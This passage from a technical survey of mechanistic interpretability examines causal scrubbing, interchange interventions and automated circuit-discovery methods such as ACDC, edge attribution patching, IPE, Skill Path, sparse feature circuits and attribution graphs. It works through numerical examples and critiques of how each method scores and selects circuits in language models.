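Chan and colleagues conclude that their high-level account held up well and that the detailed account has gaps. They chose shuffled labels as the baseline because they want to explain why the model makes its particular guesses. That aim is reasonable, but the baseline makes the percentages look better than they are. A forecast that gave every string a 26% chance of being balanced would have a loss of about 0.57, which the formula converts to 87% of the loss recovered, so a score of 88% is less impressive than it seems. The complete hypothesis has a loss of 1.22, much worse than that constant forecast. Its accuracy of 82% is better than the 74% from always answering "unbalanced", so the scrubbed model does separate the strings to some extent, but it is very confident when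 it is wrong.

In a control experiment, the researchers gave heads 1.0 and 2.0 the output of head 0.0 on a random string, and the score fell from 88% to 84%. They interpret the drop as evidence that head 0.0 matters on these paths, but it also means that a hypothesis can omit a central part of the mechanism and lose only four percentage points.

In their second study, Chan and colleagues scored the standard explanation of induction heads at only 35%. Running the induction heads on unrelated text raises the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and each score is the percentage of that rise recovered. Tested separately, the claim about values scored 90%, the claim about keys 79% and the claim about queries 51%. Including the average effect of every first-layer head raised the joint score to 62%, and the three-token window raised it to 76%. The best score, 91%, required leaving four first-layer heads unscrubbed,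 so that hypothesis explains less about what those heads do. A more specific version, which approximated three of them as attending only to the current token and resampled the error in that approximation, scored 86%. Most of these hypotheses only named paths. The last one added a feature, whether the previous-token head behaves typically at a given token, which depends on nearby quotation marks, articles and full stops. Resampling the head's attention only between cases that match on this feature raised the score to 89%.

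### Errors that cancel

Because the score is based on an average, a wrong hypothesis can pass if it makes the model worse in one respect and better in another. In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, induction heads add 10 to the logit of the right token, an inhibitory head subtracts 3, and other components add 3, for a total of 10. A hypothesis that includes only the induction heads also gives 10, so it appears complete even though it omits two mechanisms.

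Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, found false passes of this kind in synthetic graphs whose correct explanations they knew. The true hypotheses passed, and the method could measure how wrong a false one was. But some false hypotheses also passed when scrubbing improved the output on some inputs and worsened it on others. This is more likely when the original model makes many mistakes, since resampling can then correct some by chance.

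In a more extreme example from Chan and colleagues, the hypothesis supplies information that the model doesn't have. The model has to guess a bit that it can't compute. On easy rounds, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. On hard rounds, a right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 20. Answering "I don't know" always scores 0. The best strategy is to guess on easy rounds and answer "I don't know" on hard ones, which earns 0.25 points on average if both kinds are equally common.

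Suppose a researcher falsely claims that the model outputs its guess on easy rounds and the correct answer on hard ones. For a hard round whose answer is 1, the algorithm can draw any input for which the hypothesis also gives 1. Half of these are easy rounds on which the model guessed 1. The scrubbed model therefore gets half of the hard rounds right and answers "I don't know" on the rest. Its average score rises to about 2.6 points, more than ten times the original.

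Comparing the outputs on each input would expose many of these errors, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues do this with their average unexplained effect. Chan and colleagues prefer to compare averages because matching every output exactly would also require explaining the model's random errors. They add that even an exact match wouldn't prove the claims about the model's internals.

Their proposed solution is adversarial validation. A second researcher adds another hypothesis, and the combined test allows a swap only if both hypotheses allow it. A large change in the score means the first hypothesis left out something important. In the logit example, the adversary would add the inhibitory head, and the total would fall from 10 to 7.

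In the parenthesis study, for example, head 2.1's input at each position is a sum of several terms. Drawing two parts of it from different strings raised the score from 77% to 81%, and drawing four parts separately raised it to 84%, even though this makes the hypothesis more specific, which would normally lower the score. Chan and colleagues think that mixing the strings diluted the false signals of imbalance. The hypothesis also permits drawing all the parts from one string, so an adversary could demand that and return the score to 77%. Chan and colleagues have no general solution for cases where the two researchers need to rewrite the model's graph in incompatible ways.

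### Vague hypotheses, hidden steps and small samples

A hypothesis can also pass because it is very general. "The model's output shows whether the string is balanced" recovers 100% of the loss in the parenthesis study, because it permits swaps only between strings with the same label. Networks 1 and 2 would both score perfectly under it. Chan and colleagues prefer the more specific of two hypotheses, all else being equal, but they don't define specificity. They tentatively suggest a budget for how much a hypothesis may reduce the randomness of the draws. Until someone develops a measure of specificity, the score means little without a description of which swaps the test allowed.

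Even a detailed hypothesis leaves the inside of each node untested. If the interpretation has one node for sorting a list, the test gives the same result whether the model uses quicksort or mergesort. A commenter on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* notes that if the researcher breaks quicksort into several nodes, a model that uses mergesort would fail the test. The commenter suggests treating causal scrubbing as a way to compute what a hypothesis predicts. A pass is then a successful prediction, which is evidence for the hypothesis but doesn't rule out others that predict the same result.

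The test also needs enough data. If only one input in the dataset has a certain feature value, the algorithm can only replace that input with itself, so the claim goes untested. More detailed features make this more likely. Deeper hypotheses also need more draws, because a tree that extends d levels back with k parents per node has kᵈ branches. Chan and colleagues used 2,000 scrubbed samples for each parenthesis experiment, which gave standard errors of 0.03 to 0.07 for most of the losses. The difference of 0.02 between the two hypotheses about head 0.0 is therefore too small to interpret. In the induction study, they paired each text with the same counterfactual text throughout, which made comparisons between hypotheses less noisy.

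### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, compare causal scrubbing with interchange interventions, another way to test whether a network implements an algorithm. The researcher patches activations from a source input into the network's run on a base input, makes the corresponding change in the algorithm, and checks whether the network and the algorithm give the same answer. The proportion of interventions in which the answers match is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

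One of their examples is a task with two pairs of shapes, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. Suppose the first pair of the base input matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false". Replacing the values of the neurons for the second pair with their values from a source input where that pair matches should change the answer to "true". Each of the four positions can hold one of three shapes, which gives 81 possible inputs, so the researchers could test every combination of a base input and one or two source inputs on a small network they had built by hand. The network agreed with the algorithm every time.

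Every swap in causal scrubbing is supposed to leave the answer unchanged, while interchange interventions also include swaps that should change it. The two methods still sometimes test the same activations. In the parenthesis example, take "))" as the base and set A to its value on "((". The algorithm then has o = 1 and e = 1, so it predicts "balanced". Network 1 also predicts "balanced", but network 2 doesn't. Causal scrubbing produces the same pair of activations when the reference is "()" and the inputs drawn are "((" for A and "))" for B.

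The difference matters when the dataset lacks a combination of features. Without "()" in the dataset, causal scrubbing would never put o = 1 and e = 1 together, and network 2 would pass. An interchange intervention could still create the combination and expose the error. However, a real network may respond badly to a combination absent from its training data, so a correct explanation could fail. Causal scrubbing is stricter in another respect, because it also replaces everything the hypothesis omits, whereas an interchange intervention leaves the rest of the network on the base input.

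Geiger and colleagues classify causal scrubbing as a form of ablation. It uses the interpretation only to choose replacement inputs and never changes the interpretation's variables. A high score therefore doesn't show that changing o in the interpretation corresponds to changing A in the network, which a researcher would need to know before using the explanation to control the model.

Their version of the algorithm also draws a separate random input for every unimportant connection, whereas Chan and colleagues use a single random input for all the unimportant parents of a node. With separate draws, the result depends more on how finely the researcher divides the graph, because each extra node adds another independent input. Scores from the two versions are comparable only if this choice makes little difference for the model being tested.

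## Searching for the connections and paths that matter

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by choosing receivers one group at a time and interpreting the results as they went. Automated methods instead score every edge by the same rule and keep the edges that pass. These methods differ most in how much computation they need. The slowest runs the model once for each edge, while the fastest estimates every edge's score from two forward passes and one backward pass. Most of them score each edge separately, which is a problem when the question is about whole paths.

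### Removing edges one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, divided the manual work into three steps: choose a behaviour with a dataset and a metric, decide how finely to divide the model into nodes, and patch repeatedly to remove whatever doesn't matter. Their algorithm, Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), carries out the third step:

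1. Start with the complete graph, and order the nodes from the output back to the input.
2. At each node, take the incoming edges one at a time. Replace what the edge carries with its value on the counterfactual prompt.
3. Measure the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the patched model's, averaged over the prompts.
4. If patching this edge raises the divergence by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge patched for the rest of the search. Otherwise, restore it.
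5. Continue until no edges are left to test. The restored edges form the circuit.

If G is the full model and H is the current circuit, ACDC removes an edge e when

D(G‖H without e) − D(G‖H) < τ

Removed edges stay patched, so each test depends on the ones before it, and the order of testing can determine which of two redundant edges is kept. Conmy and colleagues tested later layers before earlier ones and higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones. The order changed the results in induction, one of their tasks.

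Another test of ACDC used a task in which GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. An earlier manual study had found a circuit for this task. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the manual circuit, and they covered all five types of component in it.

On other tasks, the results depended heavily on the settings. On two tiny transformers built to implement known programs, ACDC recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly with counterfactual activations. ACDC also tended to lose components like the Negative Name Mover Heads. When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference as the metric, the search removed these heads because removing them improves the right answer's score. KL divergence penalises any change in the predictions, but even with this metric the heads survived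 only at very small thresholds. Barez and colleagues say ACDC tests the absolute size of the effect, which would protect such heads, but the published algorithm uses the signed change.

ACDC tests each edge once, so it needs about 32,000 forward passes on GPT-2 small for every batch of prompts. A graph with n nodes has fewer than n² edges, so the number of passes grows at most quadratically with the number of nodes. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) overstate this growth in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* when they call it exponential. ACDC still needs many passes for a large model, or for a graph that separates the token positions.

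### Estimating every edge at once

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed replacing these experiments with a linear estimate. Let e be the vector that an edge carries, and let L(e) be the metric when the edge carries e and the rest of the clean run proceeds as normal. Near the clean value of e, L is roughly a straight line:

L(e_cf) ≈ L(e_clean) + (e_cf − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

The gradient ∂L/∂e gives the change in L per unit of change in each entry of e, measured on the clean run. Subtracting L(e_clean) from both sides leaves an estimate of the effect of patching:

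score(e) = (e_cf − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

A forward pass on each prompt supplies the two values of e, and a backward pass on the clean run supplies the gradient.

Syed and colleagues applied this to edges and called the method edge attribution patching (EAP). It needs only one backward pass because a receiver's input v is the sum of what its incoming edges carry:

v = e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + …

Adding a small amount to e₁ changes v by the same amount, so ∂L/∂e₁ = ∂L/∂v, and the same holds for every other edge into that receiver. Ordinary backpropagation already computes ∂L/∂v for every node, so each edge requires only one dot product, between the change in the sender's output and the gradient at the receiver's input.

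The linear estimate can be about 30,000 times faster than patching. Nanda considers GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 with 1,200 heads, on a prompt of 100 tokens. Patching every head at every token takes 120,000 forward passes. The linear estimate takes about as long as four, since a backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass.

To get a circuit, Syed and colleagues averaged the absolute scores over many pairs of prompts and kept the k highest-scoring edges. On two of the three tasks they tested, EAP agreed with the manual circuit better than ACDC did. EAP can't use KL divergence as its metric. On the clean run, the divergence between the model and itself is zero, its minimum, so the gradient and every edge's score are also zero.

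EAP succeeded even though its estimates were inaccurate. Syed and colleagues checked them on a model that completes Python documentation, which was small enough to patch every edge exactly. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the real effects and were about twice as large as those effects. Some of the worst errors involved edges from the embeddings. When the researchers gradually moved one of these edges from its clean value to its counterfactual one, the logit difference levelled off, while the estimate continued along the initial slope.

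EAP can beat ACDC in this comparison even if its estimates are poor, because it only has to rank the manual circuit's edges above the others. The manual circuits also contain mistakes, so agreement with them is an imperfect measure of success. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP kept gave better results on the documentation task than EAP alone, and Syed and colleagues recommend this order for future work.

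### Why saturated attention breaks the estimate

The linear estimate fails badly when attention is saturated, meaning that a head gives nearly all its weight to one token. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens. Its weight on the first, p, is the sigmoid of s, the first token's attention score minus the second's. The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p). Let s be 10 on the clean prompt and −10 on the counterfactual one.

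| | Calculation | Change in attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | sigmoid(−10) − sigmoid(10) | −0.9999 |
| Linear estimate | −20 × 0.0000454 | −0.0009 |

The patch moves the head's attention from one token to the other, but the estimate is about 1,100 times too small. The curve is almost flat at s = 10, so the gradient there doesn't reflect the steep drop near zero. An important edge into the head's query or key would rank near the bottom.

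Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found many such misses in the language model Pythia-12B. They scored nodes such as queries, keys and neurons instead of edges, but EAP relies on the same gradients. Their correction recomputes the softmax exactly with the new query or key, and uses the linear estimate only for the steps after the attention weights. This adds less computation than two forward passes.

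Kramár and colleagues also found that the linear estimate can miss a component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the metric by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a true total of 0.10. If the linear estimate overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the total becomes 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value. To find such components, they repeated the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averaged the absolute values of the resulting scores.

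Nanda considers missing a component worse than a false alarm, because exact patching can check the highest-scoring candidates but isn't run on those the search ranked too low. To check for missed effects, Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of low-scoring nodes, which gives a statistical limit on how large they could be. Nanda also found the estimate works reasonably well for small changes, such as the output of one head, and badly for large ones, such as the whole residual stream.

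### Averaging the gradient between the two inputs

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, use a method called EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients. It takes the gradient at several points between the counterfactual input and the clean one, and averages them:

score(e) = (e_cf − e_clean) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₘ) / m

Here gₖ is the gradient at point k, and with m = 1 the method reduces to EAP. In the attention example, five evenly spaced points from −10 to 10, excluding −10, are s = −6, −2, 2, 6 and 10. The slopes at these points are 0.0025, 0.1050, 0.1050, 0.0025 and almost zero, and their average is 0.043. Multiplying by −20 gives −0.86, which is close to the true change of −1. In a real model the attention score would not move in equal steps, but some of the points would probably still fall on the steep part of the curve.

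Hanna and colleagues tried between 2 and 50 steps on three tasks, including IOI. Two steps were too few, but every larger number they tried gave similarly high faithfulness. They chose five, which makes the method five times slower than EAP, though it still needs far less compute than ACDC. Integrated gradients normally need 20 to 300 steps to approximate the integral within 5%. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG does not estimate the exact patching effects accurately either, even though its circuits reproduce the model's behaviour well. Its scores are therefore better for choosing edges than for measuring how much each one contributes.

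Other methods train a mask over the edges by gradient descent, with a penalty for each edge the mask keeps. According to Barez and colleagues, these methods usually find smaller circuits, but training adds randomness and makes the result depend on choices such as the learning rate.

### The MIB benchmark

*MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, tests how well circuits reproduce the model's behaviour, so it doesn't need manual circuits to compare them with and can cover tasks that nobody has studied by hand. Researchers submit their methods' results to an online leaderboard, which scores them on a private test set. The benchmark uses each method's edge scores to build a series of circuits of increasing size, then measures the faithfulness f of each one. An empty circuit, where every edge carries counterfactual values, has an f of 0, and the full model has an f of 1. A circuit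 that leaves out the negative components can score above 1.

The benchmark then combines the results into two scores. If Cₖ is the circuit with a proportion k of the model's edges, the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) are

CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

with k going from 0 to 1. In practice, both are averages over a handful of sizes. For instance, if four equally weighted circuits have a faithfulness of 0.5, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, CPR is 0.95 and CMD is (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0) / 4 = 0.2. A high CPR is good, while the ideal CMD is zero.

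*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, recommends CPR for finding components that help the model perform the task and CMD for explaining everything the model does on it, including what hurts performance. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for correctly finding negative components. These components have large absolute scores, so they enter the circuit early, lower its faithfulness and raise CMD. The objection is reasonable for small circuits, but larger circuits need the negative components to match the full model.

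No method leads on every model and task. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026) reported that RelP, a method that treats some quantities as constants during the backward pass, had the best CMD for Llama 3.1 on three of five tasks and the second best on the other two. The paper took the competing methods' scores from the original *MIB* paper, so the comparison leaves out methods submitted since.

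### Strong edges that don't connect

A ranking of edges also doesn't determine how many to keep. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, mostly avoided this choice by keeping a score for each of the more than 79,000 edges in Gemma-2-2B and comparing the rankings for different tasks. Sun divided addition problems into 64 groups by the number of digits in each operand. The rankings differed depending on whether the longer number came first or second, and so did the model's accuracy, in some cases by more than 20%. Full rankings are enough for comparing tasks, but explaining how the model adds two numbers requires selecting a circuit.

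The highest-scoring edges may not form one. Suppose component A adds up signals from three tokens, each of which is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one. Component D gets a signal of 2 from a fourth token, and the output is A + D = 5. Patching each edge separately gives these effects:

| Edge | Drop in output |
|---|---|
| A → output | 3 |
| Fourth token → D | 2 |
| D → output | 2 |
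| Each of the three tokens → A | 1 |

The top three edges are A → output and the two edges through D. In a circuit with only these edges, A receives counterfactual values from all three of its tokens, so it outputs 0 and the total is 2. A → output is the strongest edge in the model, but it contributes nothing here because the circuit includes no route from the input to A.

ACDC can leave the same gap. With a threshold of 1.5 on the drop in output, it would keep A → output and both edges through D. It would then remove the edges into A one by one, because each removal lowers the output by only 1, even though together they lower it by 3. Every edge that ACDC keeps has a route to the output, because an edge without one has no effect when tested, but the procedure doesn't guarantee a route from the input.

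The score of 3 for A → output also shows that an edge's effect, like a site's, includes everything upstream of it. In GPT-2 small, even at a single token position, an edge from a head in layer 6 to a head in layer 9 (counting layers from zero) has 26⁶ routes from the embedding into the first head and 2 × 26² routes from the second head to the logits. The edge's score therefore combines more than 400 billion paths.

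### IPE: measuring whole paths

Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, search for paths instead of edges. The name stands for Isolating Path Effects. To score a path a→b→c→logits, they follow a change along it and leave every other input at its clean value. Let xₐ be the clean input to node a, xₐ′ its counterfactual input, and fₐ the function that the node computes. The change in each node's output is

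Δmₐ = fₐ(xₐ′) − fₐ(xₐ)

Δm_b = f_b(x_b + Δmₐ) − f_b(x_b)

Δm_c = f_c(x_c + Δm_b) − f_c(x_c)

The last change is added to the final residual stream, which the unembedding then converts to logits. A second version starts with Δmₐ = −fₐ(xₐ), which removes the path instead of giving it a counterfactual input. Both versions run only the nodes on the path, which takes much less compute than running the whole model.

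The two-layer network from the discussion of treeified graphs shows that this method isolates a single path. In that network, f₀(x) = 2x, f₁(z) = z², the clean input is 1 and the counterfactual input is 0. On the clean input, f₁ receives 3 and the network outputs 12. Along the path through both layers, the input changes by −1, so f₀'s output changes by 2 × 0 − 2 × 1 = −2. The output of f₁ then changes by (3 − 2)² − 3² = −8, and the network's output falls to 4. Path patching on the treeified graph gave the same answer. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues could already isolate one path, and IPE adds a way to search for the paths automatically. Brunello and colleagues contrast their method with earlier path patching, which they say replaces sets of paths that share edges, but this is true only of the sender-and-receiver version.

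The search goes backwards:

1. Begin with a path that contains only the logits.
2. Extend it by each node that feeds into its first node, and score each extended path.
3. Drop any path that scores below a threshold.
4. If a surviving path has reached the embedding, save it. Otherwise, extend it again.

An unfinished path starts at a node in the middle of the model, so its score includes everything upstream of that node. Brunello and colleagues assume that no complete path contributes more than the unfinished path it came from. The assumption fails when routes cancel. If one route into a node adds 3 to the output and another subtracts 3, the unfinished path scores 0, and the search stops before it finds either route.

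They considered searching forwards from the embedding, which would let them reuse the changes they had already calculated. But scoring an unfinished path in that direction requires measuring its effect through every possible continuation, which takes a full forward pass. Estimating this effect with gradients worked poorly, especially in the early layers, where a wrong decision rules out the most paths.

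In the counterfactual version, the score compares the probability of the right answer t with that of the counterfactual prompt's answer c. P is a probability before the patch and P* is the probability after it:

score = ½ × [(P*(c) − P(c)) / P(c) + (P(t) − P*(t)) / P*(t)]

If a patch lowers the right answer's probability from 50% to 40% and raises the other answer's from 1% to 2%, the score is ½ × (1 + 0.25) = 0.625. A small rise in the probability of an unlikely answer can therefore add more to the score than a large fall in the probability of the likely one.

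With a threshold of 0.0001, IPE found 97.5% of the nodes in the manual IOI circuit but only 47.6% of its edges. Brunello and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of possible edges, which grows with the square of the number of nodes. Both percentages exclude the nodes and edges that the search found outside the manual circuit. These extras matter because the search includes far more of the model as the threshold falls.

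To enter the MIB benchmark, the researchers had to convert their paths back into edge scores, scoring each edge as the sum of the scores of all the complete paths that use it. The table includes IOI and a multiple-choice task, and its EAP-IG row is for a version that works with activations.

| Method | GPT-2, IOI: CPR / CMD | Qwen-2.5, IOI: CPR / CMD | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice: CPR / CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
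| Random scores | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.28 / 0.72 | 0.27 / 0.73 |
| Exact edge patching | 2.30 / 0.02 | 1.21 / 0.49 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
| EAP | 1.20 / 0.03 | 0.26 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.07 |
| EAP-IG | 1.82 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.01 | 0.77 / 0.05 |
| IPE, removing paths | 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.47 / 0.53 |
| IPE, counterfactual paths | 2.24 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.45 / 0.54 |

The two columns of scores must come from different series of circuits. If they came from the same series, a CPR of 2.30 would require faithfulness far above 1 at many circuit sizes, and CMD would be at least 1.30. The benchmark probably selects edges with large positive scores for CPR and edges with large absolute scores for CMD. A method can therefore do well on one measure and badly on the other. On the IOI task with Qwen-2.5, for example, EAP has a slightly lower CPR than random scores but a much better CMD.

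Counterfactual IPE nearly matches exact edge patching on GPT-2, but on Qwen-2.5 its CPR of 0.35 for IOI is barely better than random. Brunello and colleagues suspect that the search found too few edges for a model of that size. Qwen-2.5 has more layers and therefore many more possible paths, and the search keeps re-testing the same edges as parts of different paths while adding few new ones. A lower threshold should help, but the number of paths grows exponentially as the threshold falls, and they consider the current version unsuitable for much larger models. Their explanation is plausible, but they don't report a more exhaustive search on Qwen-2.5 that would test it.

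The benchmark also can't show whether the paths themselves are right, because two different sets of paths can produce the same ranking once their scores are added up by edge. A fairer test would be to feed the counterfactual input to every path outside the list, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did for their hypotheses.

### Skill Path: selecting paths by frequency

A circuit for a task usually contains more than the skill a researcher wants to study, because real text involves several skills at once. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Skill Path*. They looked for the paths in GPT-2 small behind three skills: using information from the previous token, induction, and in-context learning, where the model infers a task from examples in the prompt.

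The first step splits up the MLPs. In each layer, the MLP receives the sum of the layer's input X and the attention output, and responds non-linearly to the total. Chen and colleagues write its output as

mlp(attn(X) + X) = mlp(attn(X)) + mlp(X) + Cps(X)

where the compensation term Cps(X) is whatever remains. Suppose an MLP squares its input, X is 1 and the attention output is 2. The true output is 9, the two separate terms are 4 and 1, and the compensation term is 4. Repeating the split for every head gives 29 components per layer: the skip connection, 12 heads, the MLP applied to the layer's input, the MLP applied to each of the 12 heads, two compensation terms and a bias.

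The components add up exactly to the layer's output, which Chen and colleagues present as a lossless decomposition, but any function can be decomposed this way if one term is defined as the remainder. The candidate paths don't pass through the compensation terms, so in the example they leave out 4/9 of the MLP's output, the part that depends on both inputs together. The split also applies only within a layer. Each component is a non-linear function of the layer's input, which is a sum of earlier components, so paths can still affect one another across layers.

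In the second step, the researchers prune this graph with ACDC, averaging over ten samples at a time to get a set of circuits instead of one for the whole dataset. They do the same for two altered versions of each text. One keeps only the last token, to show what the model predicts from that token alone. The other, a background text, is meant to remove the skill under study while preserving the effects of other skills.

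The third step counts paths. A path gets credit for a sample if it is in the circuit for the original text but not in the circuit for either altered version:

score(path) = number of samples with credit / number of samples

Chen and colleagues keep the paths whose score exceeds a cut-off, and report the best trade-off at 0.6 to 0.7.

The researchers tested the selected paths by removing them and counting how often the model still gave its original answer. The numbers in brackets show how many paths they removed, and the in-context learning samples in this test come from a sentiment classification dataset.

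| Samples | Random (50) | Random (500) | Previous-token (325) | Induction (466) | In-context learning (589) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 46% | 23% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Induction | 58% | 29% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| In-context learning | 61% | 23% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Removing 325 selected paths does more damage than removing 500 random ones, so the selection favours paths that the model depends on. But even removing 50 random paths changes about half of the answers, and removing 500 changes more than 70%. The random paths are also a weak control, because the selected paths appear in most of the circuits and most random ones presumably don't. A better comparison would remove paths that are equally common but unrelated to the skill.

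The test also doesn't separate one skill from another. Removing the induction paths ruins the previous-token samples as thoroughly as it does the induction samples. Chen and colleagues expect some of this overlap, since they argue that complex skills are built on simpler ones, but the table would look the same if the selected paths carried something used in every prediction.

Their other evidence for this hierarchy is mixed. They place the previous-token skill in layers 0 to 2 and induction in layers 0 to 6, yet for both skills, their list of the components that receive the most paths includes two in layer 11. They report that 74% of the edges in the induction paths appear in the previous-token paths, compared with 19% for ordinary ACDC circuits. The two skills clearly have many edges in common, but the percentage of previous-token edges that appear in the induction paths would be a better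 test of whether induction contains the previous-token skill.

ACDC tests edges by patching them, and the frequency score counts a path as present when all of its edges survive, so the score does not measure the path's own causal effect. Suppose component B passes a signal from A to the output and an unrelated signal from D to C. The edges A→B and B→C both matter, so the path A→B→C appears in every circuit and can score 100%, even though nothing from A reaches C. The score also ignores the size and direction of effects, so a path with a weak but consistent effect can outrank one that determines the answer on a third of the samples. If two paths can each produce the behaviour alone, ACDC may keep the same one every time because it tests edges in a fixed order, and the other then scores zero. Measuring the effect would require changing what each selected path carries and recording how the output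 changes, as IPE does.

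## Tracing paths between learned features

IPE and ACDC find paths made of whole heads and MLPs, but a single head or MLP can do several unrelated jobs. For example, the induction heads in the IOI circuit supply a position instead of a prediction, so finding a path through them doesn't by itself show what information it carries. Neurons are smaller but often no easier to interpret. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) points out that many neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts, possibly because models represent more concepts than they have neurons.

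Researchers therefore train a second network to find better units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the activation x at one site as a sum of learned directions:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each direction vᵢ belongs to one feature, and fᵢ is how active that feature is on the current input. The vector b is a constant, and ε is the error, or what the SAE fails to reconstruct. Training pushes most of the fᵢ to zero, and many features respond to something a person can name, such as plural nouns. A transcoder also has sparse features, but it imitates a step of the model's computation by predicting an MLP's output from the MLP's input, whereas an SAE describes the model's state at one site.

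### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) built circuits from SAE features. Their graph has a node for each feature at each token position, and another for each SAE's error. With the errors included, the nodes still add up to the model's real activations. They used gradients to estimate the effects of nodes and edges, much as EAP-IG does, and kept those whose estimated effects exceeded a threshold.

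"Sparse Feature Circuits" tested the method on subject-verb agreement, using sentences such as "The girls that the teacher sees have". About 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance in Pythia-70M, and about 500 did in Gemma-2-2B. Circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B to account for half of the performance. These figures exclude the first third of each circuit, because features there tend to respond to specific words, and those words differed between the sentences used for discovery and for testing.

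The comparison also favours features, because an error node counts as one node even though it is a whole vector. When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes from the residual stream, the circuits' best performance dropped sharply. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) takes this to mean that the readable part of the circuit relies on a part nobody has interpreted.

The researchers raised the threshold until the circuits were small enough to label by hand, with 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. Both models appeared to use two pathways. In the first, features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. In the second, features that detect the clause's boundaries help carry this information past "that the teacher sees". These circuits had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so they explain about a fifth of the behaviour.

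### Attribution graphs

If SAEs describe the states before and after an MLP, the effect of one feature on another still depends on everything else that enters the MLP. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this by replacing the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

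The result is a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, and the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest cases. To get closer to the original, the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt:

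1. Run the original model and record its attention weights, normalisation factors and MLP outputs.
2. Replace each MLP with the transcoder's output, plus the difference between that output and the true one. This difference is the error node for that layer and token.
3. Hold the error nodes, attention weights and normalisation factors at their recorded values.

The local model reproduces the original model's output exactly on that prompt. It would do so even if the transcoder always output zero, because the error nodes would then contain the entire MLP output, so the match isn't evidence that the transcoder captures the right mechanism.

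Once these values are fixed, the computation between any two features is linear. An attribution graph shows the active features, token embeddings, error nodes and output logits, with an edge for each direct effect. An edge's weight is a × w, where a is the source feature's activation on this prompt and w is the effect of raising that activation by 1.

### Adding up the paths

In a hypothetical example, a feature S has an activation of 1. Raising S by 1 raises a second feature, M, by 0.5 and directly raises the logit by 0.3. Raising M by 1 raises the logit by 0.4.

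| Path | Effect on the logit |
|---|---|
| S → M → logit | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 |
| S → logit | 0.3 |
| Both paths | 0.5 |

As in any linear model, a path's effect is the product of the effects w on its edges, and the total effect is the sum over paths. This works only while the same features stay active, because each feature outputs zero when its input is below a threshold. Suppose M also gets 0.1 from elsewhere and has a threshold of 0.4. Removing S lowers M's input from 0.6 to 0.1, which switches M off. M falls by 0.6 instead of 0.5, so the logit falls by 0.54 instead of 0.5.

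A single edge can also combine many paths through the original model. The edge from S to the logit covers every path through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads that doesn't pass through another feature. The graph divides the MLPs more finely than path patching does, but it merges paths that go through different heads.

A raw graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and scale the edges into each node to sum to 1. If N is the matrix of scaled edges, the influence of every node on every other is

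B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix, N² adds up the two-edge paths, N³ adds up the three-edge paths, and so on. Pruning by influence typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. Because the signs are gone, influence can differ greatly from the total effect. If M lowered the logit by 0.6 per unit, the two paths from S would cancel, but S would still have a high influence.

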